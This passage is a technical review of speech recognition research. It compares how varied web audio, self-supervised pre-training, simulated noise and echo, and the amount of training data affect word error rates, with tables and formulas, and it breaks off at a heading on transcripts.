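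Pfisterer and colleagues did the same with parliamentary audio alone. They fine-tuned Whisper large-v3-turbo on 143 to 365 hours in each of six languages, and WER on FLEURS fell by an average of 41.8%. In Maltese it fell from 72.2% to 25.9%, and in Icelandic from 20.0% to 15.0%. FLEURS comes from a different source than the training data, so the gains transferred from debates to read speech. But the team chose the six languages because Whisper was worst at them, and trained on the segments whose text best matched the audio. The model was mostly learning languages it had handled poorly, and a few hundred hours of audiobooks might have helped as much.

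## Unlabelled audio in pre-training and experiments that vary one factor

In the experiments with debates and television, changing the audio nearly always meant changing the transcripts too. Self-supervised pre-training lets researchers change the kind of audio used in the first stage while keeping the same fine-tuning transcripts.

Most of these studies use wav2vec 2.0. Its lower layers turn the audio into one representation for every 20 milliseconds, and pre-training hides some of these. For each hidden one, the network has to pick the correct representation from a set that also contains 100 wrong ones. To do this, it has to learn which sounds tend to occur together.

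An early study, *Learning Robust and Multilingual Speech Representations* (Kawakami, Wang and colleagues, 2020), suggested that pre-training on varied audio helps. It compared a network pre-trained on LibriSpeech audiobooks with one pre-trained on about 8,000 hours of varied, often noisy audio. Both were then used to train recognisers on LibriSpeech transcripts. On telephone conversations, the word error rate (WER) was 63.7% with the first network and 53.0% with the second. A recogniser without pre-training had a WER of 61.6%, so pre-training on audiobooks alone had not helped. But the varied collection had eight times as many hours and seems to have included audio from the telephone corpus used for the test.

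### Adding audio from the target domain

In *Robust wav2vec 2.0*, Hsu, Sriram and colleagues (2021) varied which domains were included in the pre-training data. They used three: 960 hours of audiobooks, about 450 hours of TED talks and about 2,300 hours of telephone conversations. They pre-trained a model on each of the seven possible combinations and fine-tuned each model separately on 10 transcribed hours from each domain.

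Adding unlabelled audio from the test domain to pre-training lowered WER in every comparison. A model pre-trained only on audiobooks and fine-tuned on audiobook transcripts had a WER of 36.5% on telephone conversations, and adding telephone audio to pre-training cut it to 16.1%. Adding TED audio cut WER on TED talks from 12.9% to 8.9%. Each recogniser used a language model built from text in the test domain, so unfamiliar vocabulary was less of a problem than it would be in practice.

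Hsu and colleagues then pre-trained a model with 300 million parameters on 60,000 hours of audiobooks, the telephone audio and Common Voice. After fine-tuning on LibriSpeech, its WER on three telephone tests was between 9.8% and 14.6%. Fine-tuning on telephone transcripts instead gave 4.9% to 9.9%, and an earlier model trained on LibriSpeech without pre-training had 19.3% to 27.5%. They conclude that unlabelled audio from the target domain closed 66% to 73% of the gap between the earlier model and the one fine-tuned on telephone transcripts. This overstates the effect of the telephone audio, because the earlier model also had a different design and no pre-training on the audiobooks. In the smaller experiment, though, the weaker model was pre-trained on audiobooks, and pre-training on all three domains still closed 76% of the gap.

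### Domains absent from pre-training

Those gains came from matching the test domain, so the team also tested the models on three datasets not used in training, which were Wall Street Journal sentences read aloud, Common Voice and VoxPopuli. The table gives WER after fine-tuning on 10 hours of audiobooks.

| Pre-training audio | Distinct hours, approx. | Wall Street Journal | Common Voice | VoxPopuli |
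|---|---|---|---|---|
| TED talks | 450 | 9.9% | 34.5% | 16.7% |
| Audiobooks | 960 | 9.2% | 31.5% | 18.5% |
| Telephone | 2,300 | 12.8% | 43.1% | 24.7% |
| TED talks and audiobooks | 1,400 | 8.0% | 27.3% | 14.4% |
| TED talks and telephone | 2,800 | 9.8% | 32.0% | 16.7% |
| Audiobooks and telephone | 3,300 | 8.7% | 28.3% | 16.2% |
| All three | 3,700 | 8.4% | 27.1% | 15.4% |

Pre-training on two domains was usually better than on one, which supports the variety claim. Every model trained for 800,000 steps, so models given more audio did not train for longer. The amount of distinct audio does not explain the ranking either, since TED talks and audiobooks together beat audiobooks and telephone calls on all three tests with less than half the audio. Adding the telephone audio to TED talks and audiobooks raised WER on two of the tests. The telephone audio helped more when the transcripts also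 came from telephone calls, lowering WER on Common Voice from 37.6% to 30.9%.

In another experiment, the team fixed the pre-training audio at 450 hours and varied the share of audiobooks, with TED talks making up the rest. They tested the models on a harder set of LibriSpeech recordings.

| Share of audiobooks | WER, TED transcripts | WER, audiobook transcripts | WER, telephone transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
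| None | 23.1% | 16.1% | 28.7% |
| 25% | 16.0% | 12.6% | 20.8% |
| 50% | 14.5% | 11.5% | 18.3% |
| 75% | 14.2% | 11.0% | 18.8% |
| 100% | 15.7% | 10.8% | 18.9% |

Replacing the first quarter brought most of the gain. When the transcripts came from TED talks, a mixture did better than audiobooks alone, even on an audiobook test. Hsu and colleagues suggest that some of the pre-training audio should match the transcribed recordings. Differences of a point or two are less certain because each figure appears to come from a single run. In a similar experiment with 450 hours of TED talks and 100 of audiobooks, WER with TED transcripts was 18.8%, nearly three points worse than for the 25% mixture here.

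### Changing one property at a time

Audiobooks and telephone calls differ in speakers, vocabulary, sentence structure and sound quality at once. To separate some of these factors, Sanabria, Hsu and colleagues made artificial versions of the pre-training audio in *Measuring the Impact of Domain Factors in Self-Supervised Pre-Training* (2022). They had a speech synthesiser read the same texts in different numbers of voices, or read altered texts. They also cut real LibriSpeech recordings into pieces and rejoined them in a different order. They always fine-tuned on the same 10 hours of real LibriSpeech and tested on LibriSpeech.

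The table gives WER on the harder test recordings. In these runs, the team had already trained the network's lower layers on real speech, so the figures mostly reflect what the upper layers learned.

| Change to the pre-training audio | WER before | WER after |
|---|---|---|
| 100 synthetic voices reduced to one | 32.0% | 37.1% |
| Audiobook texts replaced with telephone transcripts | 37.1% | 39.7% |
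| Words shuffled, synthetic speech | 35.5% | 36.5% |
| Words shuffled, real recordings | 19.8% | 23.9% |
| Speech sounds shuffled, synthetic speech | 35.5% | 46.6% |
| Speech sounds shuffled, real recordings | 19.8% | 40.6% |
| Sentences synthesised two words at a time | 35.5% | 42.2% |

Speakers and the order of sounds within words mattered, while vocabulary and word order hardly did. The effect of speakers was larger without the ready-trained lower layers. WER then fell from 54.1% with one voice to 40.9% with 50, but only to 39.3% with 100. In the earlier study by Hsu and colleagues, real telephone audio had nearly doubled WER on audiobooks. Because vocabulary had so little effect here, most of that increase must come from how telephone speech sounds, including its speakers and their style, rather than from its words.

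With artificial audio, a difference between two models has one intended cause. No real corpus offers the same 960 hours of text read by one person and then by a hundred. But artificial audio is less realistic. A model pre-trained on 109 synthetic voices had a WER of 38.7%, twice the 19.3% of a model pre-trained on real LibriSpeech, and that gap is larger than the effect of most of the changes tested. Speech synthesised from a telephone transcript also lacks the mumbling and interruptions that usually come with such words.

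Cutting real recordings has side effects. When the team cut them at random points instead, matching the speech sounds in number and length, WER was 39.5%, about the same as for shuffled sounds. The cuts alone could therefore explain that result, so the synthetic version is better evidence. Sanabria and colleagues also left out the acoustic environment, including the microphone and the room, which is the biggest gap for judging web audio. Their results bear on the variety claim but not the noise claim.

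Berrebbi, Collobert and colleagues (2022), in *More Speaking or More Speakers?*, ran a cruder version of the speaker experiment on real recordings, using subsets of LibriSpeech with different numbers of speakers. With 108 hours of pre-training audio, going from 260 speakers to 2,087 lowered the WER of wav2vec 2.0 large from 48.9% to 46.5%. Increasing the audio to 430 hours with the same 2,087 speakers lowered it to 21.9%. This need not contradict the synthetic result, in which the benefit of extra voices levelled off at about 50, since the smallest real set already had 260. All the speakers were reading audiobooks, so the experiment can't show what a wider range of speaking styles would add.

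### Varying the source at fixed hours

Whetten, Parcollet and colleagues (2026) tested diversity at a much larger scale in *A Study of Data Selection Strategies for Pre-training Self-Supervised Speech Models*. They started with 25,000 hours of English that already mixed read, conversational, clean and noisy speech, chose half of it in several ways, and pre-trained a 100-million-parameter model on each half. To make a diverse half, they used software to group the clips by sound, speaker or meaning and sampled evenly from the groups. They pre-trained every model for 200,000 steps, then fine-tuned it on the same 250 hours.

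| Pre-training audio | Hours | WER |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 25,200 | 18.08% |
| Random half | 12,600 | 18.54% |
| Diverse in sound | 12,600 | 18.39% |
| Diverse in speakers | 12,600 | 17.97% |
| Diverse in meaning | 12,600 | 18.42% |
| Longest clips | 12,600 | 17.77% |
| Longest clips, diverse in speakers | 12,500 | 17.42% |

Of the three diverse halves, only the one chosen for its speakers was significantly better than a random half, and in a smaller version of the experiment none of the three was. This is weak evidence against the variety claim, because a random half of a varied pool is itself varied, and the fine-tuning and test audio had the same mixture. A developer who already has such a pool gains little by balancing it further. The experiment did not test what happens when a developer starts with audiobooks.

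Clip length mattered here, as it seemed to in the OLMoASR and Google experiments. The selection of longest clips had a median length of about 15 seconds, compared with 5 to 10 seconds for the other selections.

Vaessen, Ordelman and van Leeuwen (2025), in *Self-supervised learning of speech representations with Dutch archival data*, came closer to testing the claim about noise. They kept the pre-training set at LibriSpeech's 960 hours and altered 10% or 33% of the recordings in each batch. After fine-tuning on 100 hours, the WER on LibriSpeech test-other was 31.5% with unaltered audio, and 32.3% or 33.2% with background noise mixed in, depending on the share altered. Replacing a third of the recordings with pure noise raised it to 42.0%, and training failed when songs were mixed in. They tested only on LibriSpeech, so the results show how noise in pre-training affects recognition of audiobooks,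 but not whether it helps in noisy places.

The same team had 81,000 hours of Dutch television, and pre-training on the raw recordings failed too. They then used Whisper and other software to find clean stretches of speech, which left 55,700 hours. A model pre-trained on these hours can be compared with an existing model of the same size, pre-trained on 56,000 hours in 53 languages. The batch sizes and numbers of steps imply that each model processed about 333,000 hours, counting repeats. On broadcast news that neither had trained on, the television model had a lower WER after each kind of fine-tuning, for example 11.1% against 14.3%. But the test was also Dutch broadcast audio, so the advantage may come more from the matching language and type of programme than from the variety of the training audio.

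### How narrow fine-tuning can undo the benefit

The choice of transcribed recordings mattered even more in the Dutch experiment. On broadcast news, the television model had a WER of 28.5% after fine-tuning on audiobooks, 23.2% after Common Voice and 11.1% after a corpus of spoken Dutch chosen to suit the test.

Radford and colleagues made the risk of fine-tuning a central argument for Whisper. A self-supervised network must be fine-tuned on transcripts before it can write text, and fine-tuning on one dataset may teach it patterns that hold only there. They cite an image model whose accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2% after fine-tuning on ImageNet, with no average gain on seven other image datasets of the same objects.

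*Transliterated Zero-Shot Domain Adaptation for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024) gives the mathematical reason why fine-tuning offers no guarantee outside its own domain. A training step changes a layer's weights W by a combination of the representations z₁, …, zₙ of the fine-tuning recordings. For an unfamiliar recording with representation z′, the layer's output changes by

ΔW z′ = −η Σᵢ gᵢ (zᵢ · z′)

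where η is the step size and gᵢ is the error signal for recording i. If z′ is at right angles to every zᵢ, all the products are zero and the step does nothing for that recording. If they overlap partly, the output shifts, but the loss never checks whether the shift helps. Large changes can distort what the network learned in pre-training.

Models that have already learned from transcripts can lose robustness in the same way. In the Turkish experiments described earlier, Gündüz found that the loss grew as the fine-tuning data became less varied. Across 20 conditions, the most varied mixture raised WER by 1.3 points over the original model, and a mixture made up mostly of synthetic news raised it by 4.4 points. A later attempt used 875 hours from more sources, a larger Whisper model and averaged checkpoints, but it did only about as well as the original on read sentences, at 8.16% against 8.26%.

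In his Kazakh experiment, fine-tuning on 12.5 hours of crowdsourced recordings lowered Whisper's WER by 10.0 points on parliamentary speech but raised it by 1.8 on television news, 3.6 on radio and 6.7 on podcasts. MMS, a model built on wav2vec 2.0, improved on all four. This is the opposite of what one would expect from Radford and colleagues' argument, but the two models differ in many ways besides their pre-training, and MMS may have had more room to improve.

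A large and varied pre-training set does not guarantee robustness in image recognition either. In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned classifiers on one unusual set of pictures and tested them on seven others. Models pre-trained on two billion captioned web pictures were among the most robust before fine-tuning, but after fine-tuning on small sets they were less robust than models pre-trained on far fewer pictures. Models pre-trained on 100 million web pictures did not have this problem, nor did those trained on category labels instead of captions.

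### Models trained with transcripts from the start

The finding that vocabulary and word order hardly matter is the least likely to apply to a model like Whisper. A wav2vec 2.0 network produces no words during pre-training, but Whisper's decoder learns from text throughout training, so varied text may help it.

Variety in speakers and sound probably helps other kinds of training too. Berrebbi and colleagues also tried self-training, in which a recogniser first learns from transcripts and then trains on its own transcriptions of unlabelled audio. Drawing the 10 hours of transcribed audio from 120 speakers instead of 24 lowered its WER from 28.3% to 23.2%. The same change lowered the WER of wav2vec 2.0 large from 52.6% to 49.7%. *Towards Pretraining Robust ASR Foundation Model with Acoustic-Aware Data Augmentation* (2025) reports that models trained with transcripts gain more robustness from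 acoustic diversity than from linguistic diversity, at least when the training set is small.

The trouble with music and raw broadcasts may be specific to wav2vec 2.0, the only pre-training method that Vaessen and colleagues tested. Whisper's training audio included stretches without speech, which its developers used to train the model to recognise when nobody is talking.

Fine-tuning on a single domain may also hide some of the benefit of varied audio. HuBERT XL was fine-tuned on LibriSpeech, which may partly explain its poor score on Speech Robust Bench, and most of the models compared here also learned from transcripts in a single domain. A model trained throughout on varied audio with transcripts avoids this narrow final stage, so it may gain more from the same recordings if the transcripts are accurate.

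## Real recordings against simulated noise

Even if training on web audio makes a recogniser robust, using software to add noise and echo to clean recordings may achieve the same result for less money. On this view, a model needs exposure to noise and echo during training, and software can supply both. In *A Study on Data Augmentation of Reverberant Speech for Robust Speech Recognition*, Ko, Peddinti and colleagues say developers usually take this approach because suitable recordings are expensive to collect. Clean recordings often have accurate transcripts already, and a developer can reuse one sentence many times with different noise.

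### How software adds noise and echo

To add background noise, a program picks a noise clip, repeats or trims it to the length of the speech, multiplies it by a gain g and adds the two signals together:

y(t) = s(t) + g × x(t)

Here s is the speech, x is the noise and y is the noisy result. The gain determines the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). The program measures the strength of each signal by its root mean square (RMS), the square root of the average squared value. Patel, Behera and Sharma (2026), in *NOPE-HYPE*, start from the definition of the SNR in decibels and solve it for g:

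SNR = 20 × log₁₀(RMS(s) / (g × RMS(x)))

g = (RMS(s) / RMS(x)) × 10^(−SNR/20)

Suppose the speech has an RMS of 0.10, a clip of traffic has an RMS of 0.05, and the developer wants an SNR of 10 dB. The gain applied to the traffic is 2 × 10^(−0.5), or about 0.63. The traffic then has an RMS of 0.032, so the speech has ten times the power of the traffic. For an SNR of −10 dB, the gain is 6.3 and the traffic has ten times the power of the speech.

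Echo requires a room impulse response, which describes what a microphone picks up after a single very short sound in a room. Developers can record one or calculate it. The program then convolves the speech with it:

r(t) = Σₖ h(k) × s(t − k)

The value h(k) is the strength of the sound that arrives with a delay of k. For example, a room with one reflection might add a half-strength copy of the speech 50 milliseconds after the original. Real rooms have many reflections, which blur each word into the next.

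The method works well on echo. Balam, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Noise Robustness of an End-to-End Neural Model for Automatic Speech Recognition*, took an NVIDIA model trained on 6,268 hours of mostly read and telephone speech. They continued its training on the same recordings, altering a fifth of them at random, drawing on 106,465 noise clips and 66,101 room responses. They tested it on LibriSpeech test-clean, replayed and re-recorded in four real rooms. The word error rate (WER) fell in all four, for example from 29.2% to 17.6% in the largest. On the original test recordings it rose only from 3.9% to 4.0%, but it rose to 72.9% when the team applied room responses to every training example.

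### What added noise leaves out

Hannun and colleagues recognised that adding noise to recordings doesn't capture the Lombard effect, the way people change their voices in loud places. According to Ma, Petridis and Pantic (2019), in *Investigating the Lombard Effect Influence on End-to-End Audio-Visual Speech Recognition*, people in noise speak louder and at a higher pitch, lengthen their vowels, and shift the resonances that distinguish one vowel from another.

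Ma and colleagues recorded 54 speakers reading short sentences, half in quiet and half while hearing loud noise through headphones (Lombard speech). They trained models on the quiet readings mixed with babble (many voices at once) and tested them on both kinds of reading, also mixed with babble. The audio-only model did better on the quiet readings than on the Lombard readings when the SNR was above −3 dB, and worse when it was below. Adding noise to quiet speech can therefore make a test too easy or too hard.

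Training on Lombard speech gave the best results, but a model may not need much of it. When the model also used video of the speaker's face, adding a quarter as much Lombard speech as quiet speech closed half the gap in results between training on quiet speech and training on Lombard speech. All the sentences had six words from a small vocabulary, so the size of the effect in ordinary speech is uncertain.

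Overlapping and unplanned speech are harder to imitate. Software can mix in extra voices, but those voices don't interrupt the main speaker or wait for an answer. Adding restaurant noise to a sentence read aloud doesn't give it the hesitations, restarts and half-swallowed words of conversation.

In *SimClass*, Attia, Liu and Espy-Wilson (2025) went further than most in trying to imitate a real setting. They joined recordings of children talking to a virtual tutor with university lectures and school lessons from YouTube, and made the voices overlap by up to a second in a fifth of the files. For background noise, they used a video game engine to simulate a classroom with 20 chattering children. The engine calculated how the children would sound to a microphone moving through the room.

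They then fine-tuned the same model on 313 hours of this simulated classroom speech, on about 10 hours of real lessons, or on both. On other lessons from the same collection as the real training audio, WER was 26.3% with simulated speech and 21.1% with real speech. On lessons from a different collection, simulated speech was slightly better, at 31.7% against 32.4%. Training on both gave the lowest WER on each test, 19.6% and 28.5%, so the simulated speech helped even alongside real speech. An hour of real classroom audio probably helped much more than an hour of simulation, since about thirty times as much simulated audio gave only a slightly lower WER on the second test.

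Simulation can come closer to real recordings when people read from a script. In *An analysis of environment, microphone and data simulation mismatches*, Vincent, Watanabe and colleagues (2017) studied a dataset of people reading newspaper sentences to a tablet on buses, in cafés, in pedestrian areas and on streets. The dataset also includes simulated recordings, made by mixing clean readings with background noise from similar places. Most methods performed consistently on real and simulated recordings and could benefit from training on the simulated ones. The exception was a form of beamforming, which combines several microphones to favour sound from the speaker's direction. The training set had 1,600 real sentences and 7,138 simulated ones, so this comparison didn't use equal hours of each type either.

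### Pooled recordings and added noise in one design

The most useful experiment tested both more varied recordings and added noise on a single model design. *Rethinking Evaluation in ASR* (Likhomanenko, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a 270-million-parameter model trained at Facebook on each of five public sources separately, and then on all five together. The team then continued training the pooled model with simulated noise. Each recording had a 40% chance of being mixed with a clip from AudioSet, a large collection of everyday sounds, at an SNR between 0 and 40 dB, and a 20% chance of having a room response applied.

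They tested every model on CHiME-6 and on a private collection of social media videos, divided into clean, noisy and extreme sets. None of the public training sets included either source. For comparison, they also trained a model on 5,000 hours of the videos. The table gives WER without a language model.

| Training audio | Hours | CHiME-6 | Clean videos | Noisy videos | Extreme videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
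| Newspaper sentences read aloud | 81.5 | 95.8% | 66.3% | 73.1% | 80.2% |
| TED talks | 452 | 70.5% | 24.1% | 32.0% | 44.1% |
| Common Voice | 693 | 77.9% | 65.4% | 70.5% | 73.5% |
| LibriSpeech | 960 | 79.6% | 28.5% | 37.6% | 50.3% |
| Telephone conversations | 2,300 | 67.0% | 28.8% | 33.8% | 44.7% |
| All five | 4,500 | 56.9% | 16.0% | 22.4% | 32.9% |
| All five, with added noise and echo | 4,500 | 51.7% | 15.6% | 21.5% | 32.7% |
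| Social media videos | 5,000 | not reported | 14.6% | 19.1% | 27.9% |

On CHiME-6, pooling the sources lowered WER by 10.1 points from the best single source, and adding noise and echo lowered it by another 5.2. The final WER of 51.7% was close to the official baseline system's 51.3%, and that system trained on CHiME-6 and used a language model. The best single model in the CHiME-6 challenge reached 38.6%, so training on matched audio still had a large advantage. The test audio was also easier to transcribe than the raw recordings, because the team first used software to separate the speakers' voices from other sounds.

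On the videos, pooling sources lowered WER by 8 to 11 points from the best single source, and adding noise and echo lowered it by only another 0.2 to 0.9 points. Echo may explain the difference from CHiME-6, which was recorded with distant microphones, whereas many people film themselves from close by.

Pooling the sources added hours as well as variety, so its gain doesn't come purely from variety. But hours alone don't explain how the single sources ranked. On clean and noisy videos, a model trained on 452 hours of TED talks did better than models trained on 2,300 hours of telephone calls or 960 hours of audiobooks. The comparison with and without added noise is better controlled because both models had the same 4,500 distinct hours, although the second trained for longer.

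The last two rows of the table come close to comparing training on real recordings with training on simulated noise at equal hours. The model trained on real videos beat the pooled model with added noise by 1.0 point on clean videos, 2.4 on noisy ones and 4.8 on extreme ones. The gap grows with the difficulty of the audio, as expected if real recordings taught something that simulation did not. But the videos were in-distribution only for the model trained on them, and that alone could explain the gap. CHiME-6 would have been a fairer test because it was out-of-distribution for both models, but the team did not report the video model's score on it.

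A small amount of target audio made more difference than simulated noise. Likhomanenko and colleagues fine-tuned both pooled models on 10 minutes to 100 hours of the videos, without adding noise at this stage.

| Videos used for fine-tuning | Noisy videos, pooled | Noisy videos, pooled with added noise | Extreme videos, pooled | Extreme videos, pooled with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 21.5% | 32.9% | 32.7% |
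| 10 minutes | 21.6% | 20.8% | 31.3% | 30.4% |
| 1 hour | 19.2% | 18.8% | 28.3% | 28.1% |
| 10 hours | 17.8% | 17.9% | 27.2% | 27.3% |
| 100 hours | 17.4% | 17.5% | 26.8% | 26.8% |

With one hour of videos, both models came close to the one trained on 5,000 hours of videos, and with ten hours they surpassed it. The benefit of the earlier noise training shrank as the amount of target audio increased, and it had disappeared by ten hours. A developer with even a few hours of transcribed recordings from the intended setting may therefore gain little from simulated noise.

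To find the public test set that best predicts performance on the videos, the team fitted a line from each test set's WER to the average WER on the three video sets. TED-LIUM was the best predictor and explained 90% of the variation between models, while Common Voice explained 20%. They then fitted all the test sets together with a method that sets the weights of unhelpful predictors to zero. LibriSpeech test-clean and the newspaper sentences got zero weight, and only TED-LIUM had a clearly positive weight. This second analysis uses six models, so it is suggestive at best, but it is still a reason not to rely on test-clean alone as the reference set. The team recommends reporting several public test sets, including TED-LIUM.

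### Diverse conversation in heavy noise

Whisper kept its lead in loud simulated pub noise even though OpenAI had not mixed noise into its training audio, which suggests that varied recordings can be enough. But in speech synthesis experiments by Kim and colleagues, adding YouTube audio worsened results in the condition they called noisy. In *Candor-LR*, Jain, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) argue that diverse recordings cannot replace training with noise.

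The training audio combined 713.5 hours of video calls between two people with two collections of mostly prepared speech, for a total of 1,370 hours. The model, AV-HuBERT, can use video of the speaker's lips as well as sound. When it was trained without added noise and tested on the calls with babble at −10 dB, its reported audio-only WER was 91.56%.

Their other figures do not support the conclusion for audio alone. After training on the same recordings with babble mixed into a quarter of them, the audio-only WER at −10 dB was worse, at 123.54%. At 10 dB it was 31.04%, against a reported 17.29% without noise training. The 17.29% may be an audio-visual result, because a model trained only on the calls had a WER of 34.60% at 10 dB from audio alone and 18.49% with video. If the 91.56% is also audio-visual, it should be compared with the model's 82.00% with video after noise training. That would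 be a modest improvement at a noise level where both models fail.

Adding noise also made results worse when the training speech was narrow. A model trained on 433 hours of prepared talks had an audio-visual WER of 38.96% on the calls at 10 dB. Training it with babble raised this to 69.53%. Jain and colleagues suggest that the model had adapted too closely to one kind of noise over one kind of speech. With all 1,370 hours, noise training no longer had this effect.

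The experiment compares models trained on the same hours of audio with and without added babble, but it includes no model trained on naturally noisy speech. A commercial recogniser produced the reference transcripts of the calls, so WER here partly measures agreement with that recogniser.

### Recorded and generated noise at equal hours

Patel and colleagues did fix the number of hours, fine-tuning Whisper medium and SeamlessM4T, a translation model from Meta, on the same 50 hours of English speech with Hindi translations in all five conditions. The speech was clean in one condition. The others added Gaussian noise (a steady hiss), pink noise (a hiss with more low frequencies), noise recorded in 12 real places, or noise from the team's simulator. The simulator imitates the frequencies of a real place, slow changes in loudness, sudden sounds such as clicks, and background chatter. Since the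 models translated the speech, WER here counts errors in the Hindi text.

| Training audio, 50 hours each | WER, SeamlessM4T | WER, Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 43.2% | 57.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 44.7% | 62.7% |
| Pink noise | 43.1% | 57.0% |
| Recorded noise from 12 places | 42.9% | 55.6% |
| Simulator noise | 42.2% | 55.5% |

Simulator noise did as well as recorded noise, and Gaussian noise was worse than none. The differences among the better conditions are small. The results also seem to come from clean test audio, since they closely match the team's other figures for clean speech. In a separate experiment on noisy test audio, simulated background chatter lowered SeamlessM4T's WER from 46.4% to 45.0%, while simulated echo raised it from 45.9% to 48.0%.

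This compares recorded and generated noise at equal hours, but it doesn't compare natural and simulated exposure. In every noisy condition, a program added the noise to speech from the same clean recordings, so no speaker had raised their voice or talked over anyone. The simulator also depended on real noise, because its settings came from recordings of real places.

The SimClass experiments suggest that the variety of the added noise matters too. Attia and colleagues kept the speech the same and changed only the noise mixed into it. On the first set of real lessons, WER was 38.6% with no added noise, 35.1% with adult babble, 32.9% with chatter from the simulated classroom, and 32.6% with a mixture of adult babble and car, metro, café, traffic and air-conditioning noise. Most of the sounds in that mixture are unrelated to schools. The order was the same on the second set. A developer may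 therefore get as much from a wide range of ordinary noises as from a careful simulation of one place.

### Simulation on a large scale

In *Mega-ASR*, Xie, Pang and colleagues (2026) built the largest of these simulations, with 2.4 million clips. They combined seven effects, such as a distant speaker, a door in the way or a dropped connection, into 54 plausible scenarios. Speech behind a door, for example, loses its high frequencies, gains some echo and gets quieter. A single severity value between 0 and 1 controls all the effects in a clip, so no clip combines extreme echo with barely audible noise. The team discarded clips with a WER above 70% because such clips made training unstable.

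They fine-tuned Qwen3-ASR-1.7B on these clips, and its average WER on three noisy benchmarks fell from 7.93% to 6.70%. The gain depended on how the benchmark was made. WER fell from 9.45% to 7.52% on sentences with noise mixed in by software, and from 8.94% to 7.35% on speech replayed through loudspeakers in real rooms. On recordings of people actually speaking in noisy places, it fell only from 4.66% to 4.41%. On the team's own 1,500 real recordings, WER fell more, from 7.51% to 6.33%, on noisy speech but rose slightly on distant speech.

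The simulated data also accounts for only part of the improvement. Ordinary fine-tuning on the clips produced roughly two-fifths of the gain on the first two benchmarks, and the rest came from training in stages and from reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for better transcripts. The model became slightly worse on clean speech, with WER on the English part of VoxPopuli rising from 6.25% to 7.44%, so the team added a small classifier that sends clean recordings to the original model.

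Xie and colleagues considered collecting online videos instead but judged this too costly and impossible to scale. They did not test that choice by training a version on natural audio of the same length. Qwen3-ASR had already trained on tens of millions of hours of audio, so these results show what simulation adds to a huge and varied collection, not whether it can replace one.

*Towards Pretraining Robust ASR Foundation Model with Acoustic-Aware Data Augmentation* comes closer to testing whether simulated variety can replace real recordings. It trained a model with the same design as Whisper base on LibriSpeech's 960 hours, with and without software that varied the speakers' pitch, loudness and vowels. With the same amount of training, the variation lowered WER from 77.3% to 63.1% on children's speech and from 56.6% to 44.9% on accented speech. Three times as much training lowered it further,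 to 58.0% and 40.3%. OpenAI's Whisper base has a WER of 31.7% on the children and 22.0% on the accented speakers. The software closed part of the gap, but Whisper base had trained on more than 400 times as many distinct hours of English, so the rest could come from quantity as easily as from real variety.

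## Other causes that can pass for an effect of noisy audio

Web audio collections differ from audiobook collections in more than background noise. They are usually larger, have transcripts of different quality, and may contain recordings from the test sets. Each of these differences can change the word error rate (WER) on unfamiliar recordings, and researchers who ignore them may attribute the change to noise. Most leave a recognisable pattern in the results, and each can be controlled for, though some controls require a lot of resources.

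### Amount of data

Training on more speech exposes a model to more words, voices and pronunciations, whatever the sound quality. Radford and colleagues measured the effect of data quantity by training Whisper medium on random portions of their audio. About two-thirds of the audio was English speech with English transcripts.

| Hours of training audio | Average WER, 12 English test sets | Average WER, other languages |
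|---|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5% | 92.4% |
| 6,811 | 19.6% | 72.7% |
| 13,621 | 14.4% | 56.6% |
| 27,243 | 12.3% | 45.0% |
| 54,486 | 10.9% | 36.4% |
| 681,070 | 9.9% | 29.2% |

Each portion was a random sample, so it had roughly the same mix of noisy and quiet audio as the whole dataset. Even so, the model trained on the smallest portion made three times as many errors in English as the model trained on all the data. The variety of web audio therefore does little to help a large model trained from scratch unless there is enough audio.

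The curve flattens quickly. A power law describes a short stretch of it:

WER = β × hours^α

Between 3,405 and 13,621 hours, the English figures give an α of about −0.54, so each doubling of the audio removes about 31% of the errors. Between 54,486 and 681,070 hours, α is about −0.04, and a doubling removes less than 3%. Researchers are therefore far more likely to mistake the effect of more audio for an effect of noise in an experiment with a few thousand hours than in one with several hundred thousand. The Facebook model trained on five pooled sources made 34% fewer errors on noisy videos than the one trained only on telephone calls, but it also had about twice the hours. At this scale, doubling the audio reduced Whisper's errors by about as much. The comparison is only suggestive, because each doubling of Whisper's audio also added new speakers and settings.

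Radford and colleagues' figures also don't separate the effect of distinct hours of audio from that of total audio seen, including repeats. They stopped training each model based on its validation loss, so the models with little audio probably also trained for less time. Ngo and colleagues separated the two by training a 74-million-parameter model on between 50,000 and one million distinct hours of web audio while holding the total audio seen constant. If these runs were as long as their main ones, the model with the smallest set went over its audio about 45 times and the model with the largest about twice.

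Twenty times as many distinct hours lowered the average WER by only 2.1 points on short recordings and 0.6 points on long ones. WER fell by 0.9 points from 50,000 to 220,000 hours, barely changed from 220,000 to 880,000, and fell by 1.5 points from there to one million. It is hard to see why an 18% increase in audio should help more than the earlier fourfold increase did, so some of the last drop is probably variation between runs. Ngo and colleagues also suggest that the model may have been too small to benefit from more audio.

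*OWLS*, from Carnegie Mellon University and NVIDIA, concludes that more data without more diversity soon stops helping, and it offers the clearest evidence of this. It trained one-billion-parameter models on 11,250 to 180,000 hours sampled from the same mixture of public corpora, then added 180,000 hours of YouTube audio from YODAS. Performance in several languages, including Korean, Polish and Dutch, had stopped improving between 22,000 and 180,000 hours, but improved greatly when YODAS was added.

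However, adding YODAS did not increase every language's hours equally. The main Korean corpus in the older mixture has 960 hours, while the cleaned version of YODAS that Peng and colleagues prepared for OWSM v4 has 10,900 hours of Korean. If the YODAS audio in *OWLS* had a similar composition, the Korean audio grew about tenfold while the total only doubled. The improvement in Korean could then come from the quantity of audio as easily as from its diversity.

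More training data should lower WER on quiet recordings as well as noisy ones, which is the easiest way to recognise its effect. Peng and colleagues tested two versions of OWSM of about the same size on audiobooks in eight languages. With the newer version, which was trained with YODAS, WER fell from 21.6% to 9.0% in Portuguese but only from 7.1% to 6.4% in English. Background noise in the training audio is unlikely to explain such a large improvement on Portuguese audiobooks. The 10,800 hours of Portuguese in the cleaned YODAS probably matter far more.

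As a control, each model should get the same number of distinct hours of audio and the same number of training steps. A test of whether adding noisy audio makes a model more robust should include a second model that gets the same number of extra hours from the clean source. Some teams keep only the number of passes over the data equal, but then the model with more audio also trains for longer.

### Transcripts

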